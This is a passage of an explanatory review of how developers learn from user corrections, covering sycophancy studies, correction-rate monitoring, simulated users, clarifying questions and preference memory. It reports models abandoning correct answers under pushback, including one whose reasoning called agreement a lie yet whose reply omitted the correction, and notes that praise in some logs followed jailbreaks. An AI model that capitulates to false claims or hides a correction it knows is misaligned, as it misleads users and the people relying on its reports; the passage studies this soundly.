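To learn from her choice, the developer multiplies this probability by the prior probability of each candidate *r* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the developer thinks that the user who asked for an introduction for Dr Patel, and got a paragraph for a paper, was equally likely to want the paragraph or a speech. Suppose also that the text she wanted is worth 2 and the other 0, and that she can either keep the paragraph or ask for a speech. With β at 1, a user who wants the speech asks for it 88% of the time, and a user who wants the paragraph asks for a speech 12% of the time. Her correction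 raises the probability that she wanted a speech from 50% to 88%. With β at 0.25, it would rise only to 62%. With two options, the formula becomes the one that developers use to train reward models from preference pairs.

This account is attractive mainly because it considers what the person could have done instead. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said that. Similarly, a user who asks for a shorter answer doesn't want an empty one. Jeon and colleagues also cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations, so they treat a punishment as a comparison with what the person expected. On that reading, "that's wrong" means that the user expected something better, and the developer still has to infer what it was.

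The formula allows for careless users but not for confused ones. Whenever β is above zero, a better option is always more likely than a worse one, so the formula treats mistakes as random slips. But a user who wants a traditional carbonara and believes it contains cream will choose the wrong recipe every time. Jeon and colleagues combine several reactions by multiplying their probabilities, which treats them as independent once *r* is known. With the numbers from the Patel example, each objection multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so ten users with the same misconception would produce odds of nearly 500 million to one in favour of cream. Lowering β would slow this down but wouldn't reverse it, so the developer would also have to model what the users believe.

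Other parts of the formula can fail too. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes an implicit set of options, so the developer may get it wrong. Some of the beginners Sharma and colleagues interviewed hadn't known they could give feedback, so their silence wasn't a decision to accept the answer. The grounding function fails when a user misreads a good answer, as in the library example, because her correction then refers to something the assistant never wrote. The formula also gives each user one fixed *r*, although she may decide what she wants only after seeing the answer. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of the human could infer a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand.

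### Separating general lessons from personal ones

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tried to filter out cases like the vegan recipe. They used one language model to extract complaints from ShareLM, a collection of open chat datasets. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each complaint contained actionable feedback that should apply to all future users with the same question, and 47.9% of the complaints passed this check.

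A human annotator then reviewed 165 of these verdicts and marked 86.1% as right, 7.3% as wrong and 6.7% as too unfamiliar to judge. Excluding the unfamiliar cases, about 92% were right. That is encouraging, but the annotator also read the model's reasoning, which may have made agreement more likely. The published figures don't separate personal requests the filter let through from general lessons it threw away. Letting personal requests through is probably worse, since training on them would change the answers everyone gets.

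The other 52.1% doesn't measure how much feedback is personal, because a complaint that says only "that's wrong" could also fail the filter by giving a developer nothing to act on. A complaint can also pass the filter and still be false. The claim that traditional carbonara contains cream would apply to every user if it were correct, so it could pass, but a developer would still need to check it.

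### Users who want a safeguard dropped

If many complaints were about refusals, training on complaints would teach the assistant to refuse less. Liu and colleagues tested this by sampling 1,000 turns that led to complaints, 1,000 that led to praise and 1,000 at random from each of LMSYS and WildChat. They grouped similar answers to find the refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat, with no meaningful difference between the answers that users complained about and the rest. Most complaints in these logs were therefore not about refusals. Even so, 2.5% of a large training set could include many requests for dangerous help.

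Perspective, a tool that rates text for abusive language, gave requests that led to complaints slightly higher toxicity scores than random requests in LMSYS, but not in WildChat. Such a tool can miss a dangerous request if the user phrases it politely, so a low score does not show that a request was safe.

The results for praise are more worrying, and they differ between the two collections. Liu and colleagues used an existing rubric to score the quality of users' requests. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because users thanked the model for good answers to concrete, demanding questions. In LMSYS, they had the lowest, and many were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. LMSYS visitors came to test models, which probably explains much of the difference. A developer who rewarded praised answers would reinforce good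 work when using WildChat, but with LMSYS would fairly often reward the model for ignoring its safeguards.

### When models accept mistaken corrections

A developer can treat an assistant's changed answer after an objection as evidence that the user was right only if models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models. But some changes are improvements, so the overall rate doesn't show whether the objections did harm.

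Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted the two kinds of change separately for four small open models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If the model starts with accuracy *a*, abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

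which is positive only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B began with 66.0% of answers right. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering again, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. With only 96 tokens it corrected 12.3%, and the gain disappeared.

At the longer reply length, Qwen3-4B's break-even accuracy, above which a challenge does more harm than good, was 76%. If the model answered 90% of questions correctly but still abandoned right answers and fixed wrong ones at the same rates, its accuracy would fall by about 8 points after the challenge. But the rates changed on an easier set of science questions, where the model began at 85.9%, abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and gained 3.9 points. Stronger models may therefore lose less accuracy than this calculation predicts, if they also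 become better at recognising when they are right.

Evidence on model size supports the same conclusion. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that both models abandoned more than 40% of their right answers under pushback and corrected no more than 14% of their wrong ones. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters abandoned right answers at 3.9 times the rate it corrected wrong ones, but the two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

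Large commercial models can differ sharply. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven of them, comparing each reply to a challenge with a reply to the same conversation without it. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when challenged. Only 15% of its replies showed numerical working without a challenge, compared with 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges, and roughly nine in ten of the challenged replies that showed working reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. A changed answer from Sonnet was therefore decent evidence that its first answer was wrong, while a changed answer from Haiku was, if anything, evidence that its first answer was right.

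The wording of an objection also affects how often a model changes its answer. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Haiku 4.5, the mild dispute had the larger effect. A developer who tests an assistant only with "are you sure?" may learn little about how it handles "I think the answer is X".

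Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared how models respond to insistence and to evidence. When a model had answered correctly, they told it the answer was something else, without giving a reason. They gave models that had answered wrongly a reference note supporting the right answer, presented either neutrally or as the user's own claim. The rates below are averages over four sets of questions.

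| Model | Abandoned a right answer under bare insistence | Corrected a wrong answer after a neutral note | Corrected it after the same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Every model was less likely to accept the evidence when the user presented it as her own. Training a model to resist insistence could also make it resist evidence. On fact-checking questions, such training made Llama 3.1 yield to insistence 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also made the model update correctly about 50 points less often. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, likewise reports that a model's willingness to change its answers does not by itself make it selective about when to change them.

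A mistaken user may also give reasons. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) had models write coherent arguments for wrong answers to exam questions, then showed these arguments to models that had answered correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their right answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. All ran with their reasoning modes switched off, so these rates may overstate the problem for models that reason before they reply. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that rebuttals citing a source led models to abandon right answers most often, while simple rebuttals led to the most corrections of wrong ones. A citation in a user's message therefore shouldn't count as an outside check until someone has looked it up.

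Long disagreements are particularly hard to learn from. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a user who never gives up a false belief. The simulated user argued with four commercial models for up to 25 turns on each of 100 questions that contained a false assumption. Within five turns, the share of questions on which a model accepted the false claim ranged from 25% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within 25 turns, the range was 65% to 97%. These figures include two to eight questions per model on which the model hadn't stated the right position at the start. Few real users would argue for so long.

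When a model gave way and the researchers could read its reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the replies they analysed. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro had explained that the sensors detect metal, but it gave way at the twelfth turn. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. A developer who treated that reply as the corrected answer would be training the assistant to repeat the user's mistake.

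## Uses that leave the model unchanged: monitoring, repair and memory

A developer who trains a model on a mistaken correction may pass the mistake on to everyone who uses the model. Uses that leave the model unchanged carry less risk. Developers can count corrections to compare versions of an assistant, the assistant can use a correction in the rest of the conversation, and a separate memory can store it for the same user's next visit. A mistaken correction then distorts a comparison, a reply or one person's stored preferences, all of which are easier to fix than a trained model.

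### The correction rate

The correction rate is the number of answers that users correct, divided by the number of answers that get any reply. The last answer in a conversation gets no reply, so if developers counted every answer, a version that led to shorter conversations would seem to need less correcting. Developers should calculate the rate separately for each type of task and each version of the model. They should also use the same detector throughout, because a new detector can change the rate even when users correct the model just as often.

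Small changes take a lot of data to detect. Suppose users corrected 8% of answers to one type of request under the old version, and the developer wants to notice a rise to 10%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of turns she needs from each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

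where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. This gives about 3,200 turns, or about 3,300 with a standard adjustment for the fact that corrections come in whole numbers.

The formula assumes that the turns are independent, but a demanding user may correct several answers in a row. If each conversation contributes *m* turns and the correlation between turns in a conversation is ρ, the developer has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With five turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, she needs nearly 6,000 turns from each version, or about 1,200 conversations. She needs that many for each type of task she wants to check separately. If she checks ten types and none has changed, she still has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

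Once she has enough data, she has to explain the change. A fall from 10% to 8% could mean that the answers improved, but it could also happen without any improvement:

- **Easier tasks.** Users correct 15% of coding answers and 5% of other answers under both versions. If coding falls from half of all requests to 30%, the overall rate falls from 10% to 8%.
- **Users giving up.** Out of 1,000 users, 100 are unhappy with an answer and all of them say so. After an update 100 are still unhappy, but 22 of them close the window. The developer now sees 78 corrections in 978 replies, which is again 8%.

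She can tell these cases apart by looking at other measures alongside the correction rate.

| Reason for the fall | What else the developer should see |
|---|---|
| Better answers | People who don't know which version wrote which answer prefer the new answers to the same requests |
| Easier tasks | The rate within each type of task stays the same |
| Users giving up | More conversations end straight after a poor answer, and more users start again with the same request |

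Assigning users to the two versions at random should give both groups similar tasks, which removes most differences of that kind. It doesn't correct for users giving up, because one version may cause more of them to leave. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, list several signs of dissatisfaction besides corrections that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa can record. Users stop the assistant, interrupt it, abandon the conversation, or repeat themselves with "I said…". The system's records of slow responses, missing responses and replies like "I don't know that one" also help.

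### Estimating satisfaction

Some developers try to estimate how satisfied a user was with the whole conversation. Lin, Neville and colleagues, in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (2024), did this for ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and a customer-service chatbot. In their method, called SPUR, a language model reads conversations already labelled satisfied or dissatisfied and writes two lists of criteria, one for how users show satisfaction and one for how they show dissatisfaction. It then uses the lists to score new conversations, so a developer can see which criteria produced a low score.

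*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a scoring prompt in this style. The model has to list the number of each criterion the conversation meets, choose "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", state its confidence, and give a one-sentence reason. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) subtracts SPUR's dissatisfaction score from its satisfaction score to get a single number from −100 to 100.

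A satisfaction score can separate corrections that led to a good result from those that didn't. On the five-point scale in *BoRP* (2026), a conversation that starts poorly can still score 4 if the user eventually approves of the answer, while open friction scores 2 and outright rejection scores 1. A correction rate would count the conversations scoring 4 and 2 alike. The scale also treats a related follow-up question as a sign of acceptance, although the user may be asking because the answer was unclear.

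These estimates are not very accurate outside the settings where developers built them. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested SPUR on three other sets of dialogues, and its scores ranged from 32% to 67% depending on the dataset and the measure. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the test included neutral users, while SPUR recognises only satisfied and dissatisfied ones. But even a perfect estimate of users' satisfaction would not show whether they were right.

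### Replaying old sessions with simulated users

Monitoring reveals a bad version only after people have used it. A developer could test a new coding agent earlier by giving it an old request and resending the user's recorded messages, but those messages respond to what the old agent did. If the user wrote "don't commit that yet" and the new agent hasn't committed anything, the message makes no sense.

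Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replace the recorded messages with a simulated user. Language models first read the session and list the user's intents, meaning the results or information she wanted. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it, and may have conditions for raising or dropping it. For example, the user may ask for a test only after the agent has built the feature. After each turn by the new agent, a model then goes through three steps:

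1. It checks the agent's work against the criteria and conditions.
2. It updates the state of each intent. An intent whose conditions have now been met becomes open, for instance, and the simulated user abandons one on which the agent has stopped making progress.
3. It chooses which intents to express and writes a message in the recorded user's style, imitating features such as length, punctuation and formality.

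The researchers score each replay on the result and the effort it took. An agent that meets *s*% of the goals scores *s* × (*n*real + 1)/(*n*sim + 1), where *n*real and *n*sim are the numbers of messages the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the agent meets 80% of the goals with three messages from the simulated user, and the real user sent five, it scores 80 × 6/4 = 120. A one-word "continue" counts as much as a long correction.

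Kim and colleagues tested the simulator on 89 recorded sessions in which the user had pushed back at least once. They gave it each conversation up to a user's reply, had it write the reply, and had another model rate how similar the result was to the real one in content and style. They also tested whether the simulator reacted to changes in the agent's behaviour. They instructed one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and another to avoid them. If the simulated user objects to the right things, the second agent should usually score higher.

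| Simulated user | Similarity, one reply (0–100) | Similarity, three replies in a row (0–100) | How often the careful agent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the list of intents and no personality | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1% |
| SWE-Interact: plays a terse colleague who reveals one requirement at a time | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together: decides when to send the user's recorded messages | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% |
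| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% |

Simulated replies therefore resemble real ones only moderately, and they drift further away when the simulator builds on its own earlier messages. The similarity ratings cover all replies, so they don't show how well the simulator imitates pushback. The test with two agents measures this more directly. With SWE-WhatIf, the careful agent won 52 tasks, lost 23 and tied 14, and its advantage over chance was statistically significant only in this case. The simulator is reliable enough to compare agents over many sessions, but not to judge a single session.

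The simulator also asked for work that the real user never requested, such as another review of the changes, in 52.2% of its replays, and it asked for something too early in 33.1%. In 96.1% of its replays, by contrast, SWE-Together let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in, because no recorded message fitted the new situation.

SWE-WhatIf assumes that users accepted every result they didn't object to, so a simulated user overlooks whatever the real one overlooked. The simulated user also won't object to a kind of mistake that the old agent never made.

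The researchers also used the replays to rank five models on 58 tasks. Their ranking agreed with one based on real users' sessions more closely than two other published rankings did, but with only five models, its lead over the closer of those two is equivalent to one pair of models being in a different order. The differences between types of session are more useful for monitoring. GPT-6 Sol came first on tasks where all the user's wishes could come up from the start, and fourth on tasks where some depended on what happened along the way. An assistant's correction rate could therefore rise if its users began to give shorter opening requests, even if the model hadn't changed.

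In a separate study, 16 people who use coding agents each supplied one of their own sessions. They predicted how three agents would rank on it, read replays of up to three turns without knowing which agent was which, and ranked the agents again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. If the second ranking had been random, about 13 would have changed their ranking and 11 their first choice, so the result suggests that people predict these replays poorly, but it doesn't show that the replays led them to a better choice. Participants said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did, and 13% did not. Three people complained that their simulated selves kept insisting on something they would have let go.

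### Repair within the conversation

A correction is most useful in the conversation where the user makes it, since she is waiting for a better answer. *Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) tests how models that take both pictures and text handle such corrections. In the exchanges it uses, a person gives instructions for moving blocks, and the instructions often fit more than one block. When the listener chooses the wrong one, the speaker corrects the choice, which is called third-position repair. The task suits this test because the chosen block is clearly right or wrong.

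In more recent work on text assistants, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's experiment with planted errors suggests that a capable model can usually make a single, clearly described repair. Models have more trouble in longer conversations. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which accuracy fell by 39% when models received their instructions in pieces. The study did not test corrections specifically, but they probably cause similar trouble, because a correction is also an instruction that arrives late, and it leaves the wrong answer in the conversation for the model to build on.

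An assistant also has to remember the correction. If a user says "use British spelling" in her second message and the assistant complies once, she may have to say it again in her sixth. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open model, lists four things that the company trained the model to do across a conversation:

- keep following a standing instruction
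- apply a conditional instruction only when its condition holds
- combine a lasting instruction with one for a single turn
- replace an old instruction with a new one

The model got a reward only if its final answer satisfied every instruction still in force, so it got none if it followed the latest correction but forgot an earlier one.

Developers can monitor repair by recording how often users correct the same point twice. They should also check some of the answers that users didn't correct again, because the user may have given up or the assistant may have agreed to something false. They can improve repair without retraining the model by telling it to state its new understanding before starting a long task. In the Patel example, the assistant might write "So this is what you'll say before she comes on stage", so the user could catch a second misunderstanding before reading a whole speech.

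### Asking before answering

Many corrections would be unnecessary if the assistant asked a clarifying question first. Teaching it to ask can involve retraining, but this requires only examples of incomplete requests, so it can be done before any user has corrected the assistant.

Zhang and colleagues examined 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked important information. To test how models handle such requests, they removed parts of complete ones. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knew the full request but revealed a missing detail only when the model asked about it. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in fewer than 11% of the cases where they needed one.

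Telling Qwen3.5-27B to ask more questions worked badly, because it asked them in response to 38% to 47% of the incomplete requests but also 43% of the complete ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained it to recognise which questions were worth asking. Before training, a stronger model proposed several questions for each incomplete request, the simulated user answered them, and the researchers recorded which details each question brought out. They repeated this from each new state of the conversation to map possible dialogues.

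A question's reward has two parts:

*R*(question) = α · min(details gained, cap) + average value of the dialogues that follow.

The first part rewards information the question brings out immediately, up to a cap. For the second part, the researchers sample several continuations from the map. A continuation's value is how well its final answer would cover what the user wanted, minus a small penalty λ for each turn. A question that brings out nothing gets the average future value at that point in the conversation, minus λ.

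Training then compares questions that the assistant could have asked at the same point. Each question's advantage *A* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises each question's probability with a weight of exp(*A*/β), where β controls how strongly training favours the best questions.

Suppose a user writes only "recommend a laptop", and the details she left out include her budget and what she will use it for. These figures are invented, with α at 0.1, λ at 0.05 and β at 1:

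| Possible question | Immediate part | Future part | Reward | Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What's your budget, and what will you use it for?" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 4.1 |
| "What's your budget?" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.54 | 0.6 |
| "What's your favourite colour?" | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.86 | 0.4 |

The training favours the first question about ten times as strongly as the third. When the researchers removed the future part of the reward, the final answers covered less of what users wanted. Without the immediate part, the model got fewer details from each question.

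After training, the model asked questions on 88% to 91% of the incomplete requests and only 5.2% of the complete ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate on complete requests to the comparison between questions, which they say discourages asking when every question would draw out little information. The formula doesn't obviously do that, because if all the questions are equally poor, each has an advantage of zero and a weight of exp(0) = 1, so training still makes them more likely. A model trained with a simpler method, which copied the best dialogues, asked questions on 6.4% of complete requests, so the low rate may come from the example dialogues.

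Better questions also explain only part of the improvement in the answers. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it covered the user's requirements. On requests with an unclear aim, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.64. It rose about as much on complete requests, from 0.58 to 0.74, even though the model hardly ever asked questions about them, so training apparently also taught the model to write fuller answers. The score rose more on the vaguest requests, from 0.38 to 0.67, and the questions probably helped in those cases.

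The simulated users always cooperated and never got impatient. If half of the requests to an assistant lack something important, a model that asks for clarification on 90% of those and 5% of the rest would begin nearly half of its conversations with a question. Some users would rather see a rough answer and correct it, as people often do with each other.

Reflection AI ran into this problem with Beam. The company trained the model on tasks such as customer service, where a simulated user sometimes held back information and the model had to ask for it. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. To correct this, the company added two automatic graders to the reward for helpfulness. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification instead. The company set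 the size of each grader's penalty according to how often the problems it flagged matched human judgements, and multiplied the reward by both results.

Reflection AI reports that the penalties reduced follow-up questions and clarifications. But a model could achieve this by never asking anything, so developers who use such penalties should also test it on incomplete requests to make sure it still asks when it needs to.

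### Rewriting requests at Alexa

Alexa learned from users' corrections years before chatbots became common, without changing the models that interpreted speech. *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that rewrote requests that were likely to fail. When Alexa misheard a band's name as "maj and dragons", some users gave up, but others tried again until it recognised "play imagine dragons". The system learned the substitution from the users who tried again and applied it for everyone.

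The researchers split three months of de-identified logs from millions of users into sessions, starting a new one whenever a user paused for more than 45 seconds. They grouped requests that Alexa had interpreted in the same way. For each interpretation, they counted how often users moved from it to each of the others and how often the session ended in success or failure. They counted a session as a failure if the user stopped Alexa or left after an error, and as a success otherwise.

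These counts form a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current one. If the matrix **Q** holds the probabilities of moving between interpretations, then

**N** = **I** + **Q** + **Q**² + … = (**I** − **Q**)⁻¹,

where **I** is the identity matrix. The entry *N*(*s*, *t*) is the average number of times that a session starting at *s* visits *t*. The system gives each possible rewrite *t* the score

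*P*(success | *t*) × *N*(*s*, *t*),

which is the probability that a session starting at *s* ends successfully at *t*. It picks the highest-scoring *t*, and leaves the request alone if the original does best.

Suppose 100 sessions start with "maj and dragons". In 60, the user gives up after the request fails. In the other 40, the user tries "imagine dragons", which succeeds 36 times. The original request scores 0 and the rewrite scores 0.36, so Alexa adopts the rewrite. Later users who would have given up can then get their music too.

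The method does not distinguish between users correcting a misunderstanding and users changing their minds. When the album *Carter Five* wasn't available, users asked for *Carter Four* instead, and the system learned to rewrite requests for *Carter Five* as requests for *Carter Four*. The researchers added a check that ran every four hours. It compared how often users had trouble with the original request and with the rewrite, and removed rewrites that did significantly worse. Once *Carter Five* became available, requests for it would begin to succeed and the check should remove the rewrite.

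Ponnusamy and colleagues give an example in which users had trouble with 6 of 8 original requests and 8 of 24 rewritten ones. They call the improvement significant at the 1% level, but their figures give a *p*-value of about 0.02. The system would keep the rewrite either way, because it rejects a rewrite only if it looks worse than the original.

Annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 rewrites to be accurate. In live tests, the system improved about 12 requests for every one it made worse, and reduced failures by more than 30% among the requests it rewrote. The researchers estimated that about 6.4% of distinct rewrites were bad and that the check removed only 12.9% of those.

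The approach worked because many people ask a voice assistant for the same songs, and nearly everyone who says "maj and dragons" means the same band. Requests to a chatbot are longer and more varied, and what a request means often depends on the user, as in the Patel example.

### Remembering one user's preferences

An alternative is to keep a separate memory for each user. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes VARS, a system that does this without changing the assistant's model. A small model reads the conversation and records preferences as cards, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". Preferences that always apply go straight into the assistant's instructions. VARS has to choose which of the other cards are relevant to the current request.

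An ordinary retrieval system would choose them by how well their text fits the request. VARS adds a bonus for the user:

score(card) = relevance to the request + **z** · **v**(card).

Here **v** is a list of 256 numbers representing the card, and **z** is a list of the same length representing the user. Their product is large when the two point in the same direction. **z** is a weighted sum of a long-term part, which VARS keeps between sessions, and a short-term part, which fades during a session and returns to zero at the start of the next one.

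VARS adjusts **z** after every turn, using the user's next message:

1. **Reward.** The system looks for words on a list. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" contribute −1, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" contribute up to +1. If the message has moved to a different topic, the system shrinks the reward. The result *r* always lies between −1 and 1.
2. **Gate.** A complaint may have nothing to do with the choice of cards, so the system multiplies its effect by a number *g*. After a strong complaint, *g* is 0.9 if no card resembled the request, since retrieval was probably at fault. It is 0.2 if a relevant card was there, since the assistant probably ignored it. For positive rewards, *g* is 0.6 when a relevant card was there and 0.3 otherwise.
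3. **Baseline.** The system keeps a running average of the user's rewards, *b* ← (1 − α)*b* + α*r*, and calculates the advantage *A* = *g*(*r* − *b*). If a user says "thanks" after every answer, her baseline approaches 1 and another "thanks" has almost no effect.
4. **Update.** Both parts of **z** change in proportion to *A* × (**v**chosen − **v**expected), where **v**chosen is the average of the cards the system used and **v**expected is the average it would expect to use given its current scores.

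Suppose a user's baseline is 0.2 and she writes "redo this", giving a reward of −1. If no card resembled her request, *A* is 0.9 × (−1.2) = −1.08, and VARS moves **z** well away from the cards it chose. If a relevant card was present, *A* is only −0.24, so **z** moves less. The update is also smaller if VARS was already likely to choose those cards, because **v**chosen is then close to **v**expected.

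The word list is crude and would count "Which of these two sentences is incorrect?" as a complaint, although the user is only asking for help. The small model that writes the cards finds 97.5% of the preferences in a test set, but only 37.7% of what it extracts is right, so the later steps have to filter out most of the cards.

Hao and colleagues tested VARS with 60 simulated users, who had an average of 43 preferences each. Each user had 60 sessions of mathematics and programming. A session timed out if the assistant hadn't finished the task within ten turns. The researchers compared VARS with several alternatives, including a system that writes a summary of lessons after every session.

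| Memory | Tasks completed | Sessions timed out | Average length of the user's messages per session, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Session summaries | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| None | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Cards chosen by relevance alone | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |

The gains over session summaries were small, and the difference in completed tasks was not significant (*p* = 0.276). The reductions in timeouts (*p* = 0.046) and in how much users had to write (*p* = 0.021) were significant at the usual 5% level, but the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double these values, and the reduction in timeouts would no longer be significant. With a further correction for testing three outcomes, neither reduction would be significant.

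The large advantage over choosing cards by relevance alone is hard to explain. After 60 sessions, the long-term part of **z** averaged only 0.0033 in length. Unless VARS gives this part a very large weight, it could rarely change which cards the system picks, let alone reduce timeouts from 44.3% to 26.4%. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, removing both parts of **z** raised timeouts only from 10.7% to 14.0%. Users with similar preferences also ended up with only slightly similar long-term vectors (correlation 0.04, not significant).

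The assistant with no memory completed almost as many tasks as the best system, so memory mainly saved users from repeating themselves. That could still be useful, but these users were all simulated and enforced fixed preferences by rule. Real users may change their minds between sessions, or want to see the steps one day and only the answer another.

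## Training on reactions and on rewritten answers

Storing a user's corrections in memory helps only that user. To improve an assistant for everyone, a developer has to change the model itself. She can treat each reaction as a rating of the answer, and train the model to give more answers like those that satisfied users and fewer like those that didn't. Or she can use the correction to produce the answer the user should have got, and train the model on that. Ratings are simpler to use, but they don't include the answer the model should have given.

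### Learning from what people do

*Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) describes an early experiment that took feedback mainly from people's actions. A system and a human partner play CerealBar, a game in which they walk around a 3D landscape and collect matching sets of cards. The system has a map of the whole landscape, but its partner can see only what is in front of her. The system plans a route for her and writes her an instruction. If she goes to the wrong card, either she has misunderstood the instruction or the system has described the route badly.

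After each instruction, the partner saw her own path from above, but not the planned one. She then said whether she had done what the instruction asked and whether it was grammatical. The researchers turned the results into training examples by three rules:

- If she answered no to either question, the instruction became a bad example for the planned route.
- If she answered yes to both and had followed the plan, it became a good example for the planned route.
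- If she answered yes to both, it also became a good example for the route she actually took, whether or not that was the plan.

The last rule makes use of misunderstandings. Suppose the plan is to fetch a card by the pond, but the system writes "take the card by the house". The partner goes to the house, sure that she has followed the instruction. The sentence describes the route to the house well, so the system learns to use it for that route. A chatbot's developer could do the same with the Patel exchange. The assistant's paragraph was not what the user meant, but it would be a good answer to "Write the opening paragraph of a paper by Dr Patel".

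Bad examples are harder to learn from. Training usually works with the logarithm of an answer's probability. For a good example this has a ceiling of zero, which it reaches when the probability is 1. For a bad example it has no floor, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training could therefore go on gaining from the same few bad instructions and neglect everything else. Kojima and colleagues multiplied the effect of each bad example by

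*P*now(instruction) / *P*then(instruction),

where *P*then is its probability when the system wrote it and *P*now is its current probability. Once training has made a bad instruction ten times less likely, it counts for a tenth as much. Without this factor, training on bad examples produced a largely unusable system.

Over 14 rounds of playing and retraining, the share of instructions that partners carried out as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. To check whether the partners had simply got better at the game, the researchers brought the original model back for the last round, and its share was only 45.1%. In a shorter comparison, they left out the two questions and trained a version only on whether the partner had completed the task. Partners completed about as many tasks with it, so their behaviour alone was enough to train on.

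The system became slightly more likely to leave out something necessary. In samples of 100 faulty instructions, the number with this fault rose from 8 in the first round to 26 in the last. Because faulty instructions had become much rarer by then, the share of all instructions with this fault rose only from about 5.5% to 7%. Every other kind of fault became less common. Kojima and colleagues suggest that partners may have made up for the missing details by exploring until they found the right card. When this happened, the system recorded a success. Chatbot users hide faults in the same way when they work out what a vague answer meant.

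### Learning from the next message

A chatbot's developer usually can't watch what the user does with an answer, so the verdict has to come from what she writes next. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested this with a method called ReSpect. In their game, a person and a model look at the same ten tangrams, which are abstract shapes that can suggest a bat to one person and a letter of the alphabet to another. The person describes three to five of the shapes, and the model has to select exactly those. Each round has four steps:

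1. The model plays about 330 games with people.
2. The original version of the model, which has had no training on the game, reads each selection together with the person's next message. It labels the message as positive or negative feedback. "No, that is a bird" is negative, while moving on to the next shape counts as positive.
3. The researchers retrain the playing model on the selections that drew positive feedback, using the data from all rounds so far.
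4. The retrained model plays the next round.

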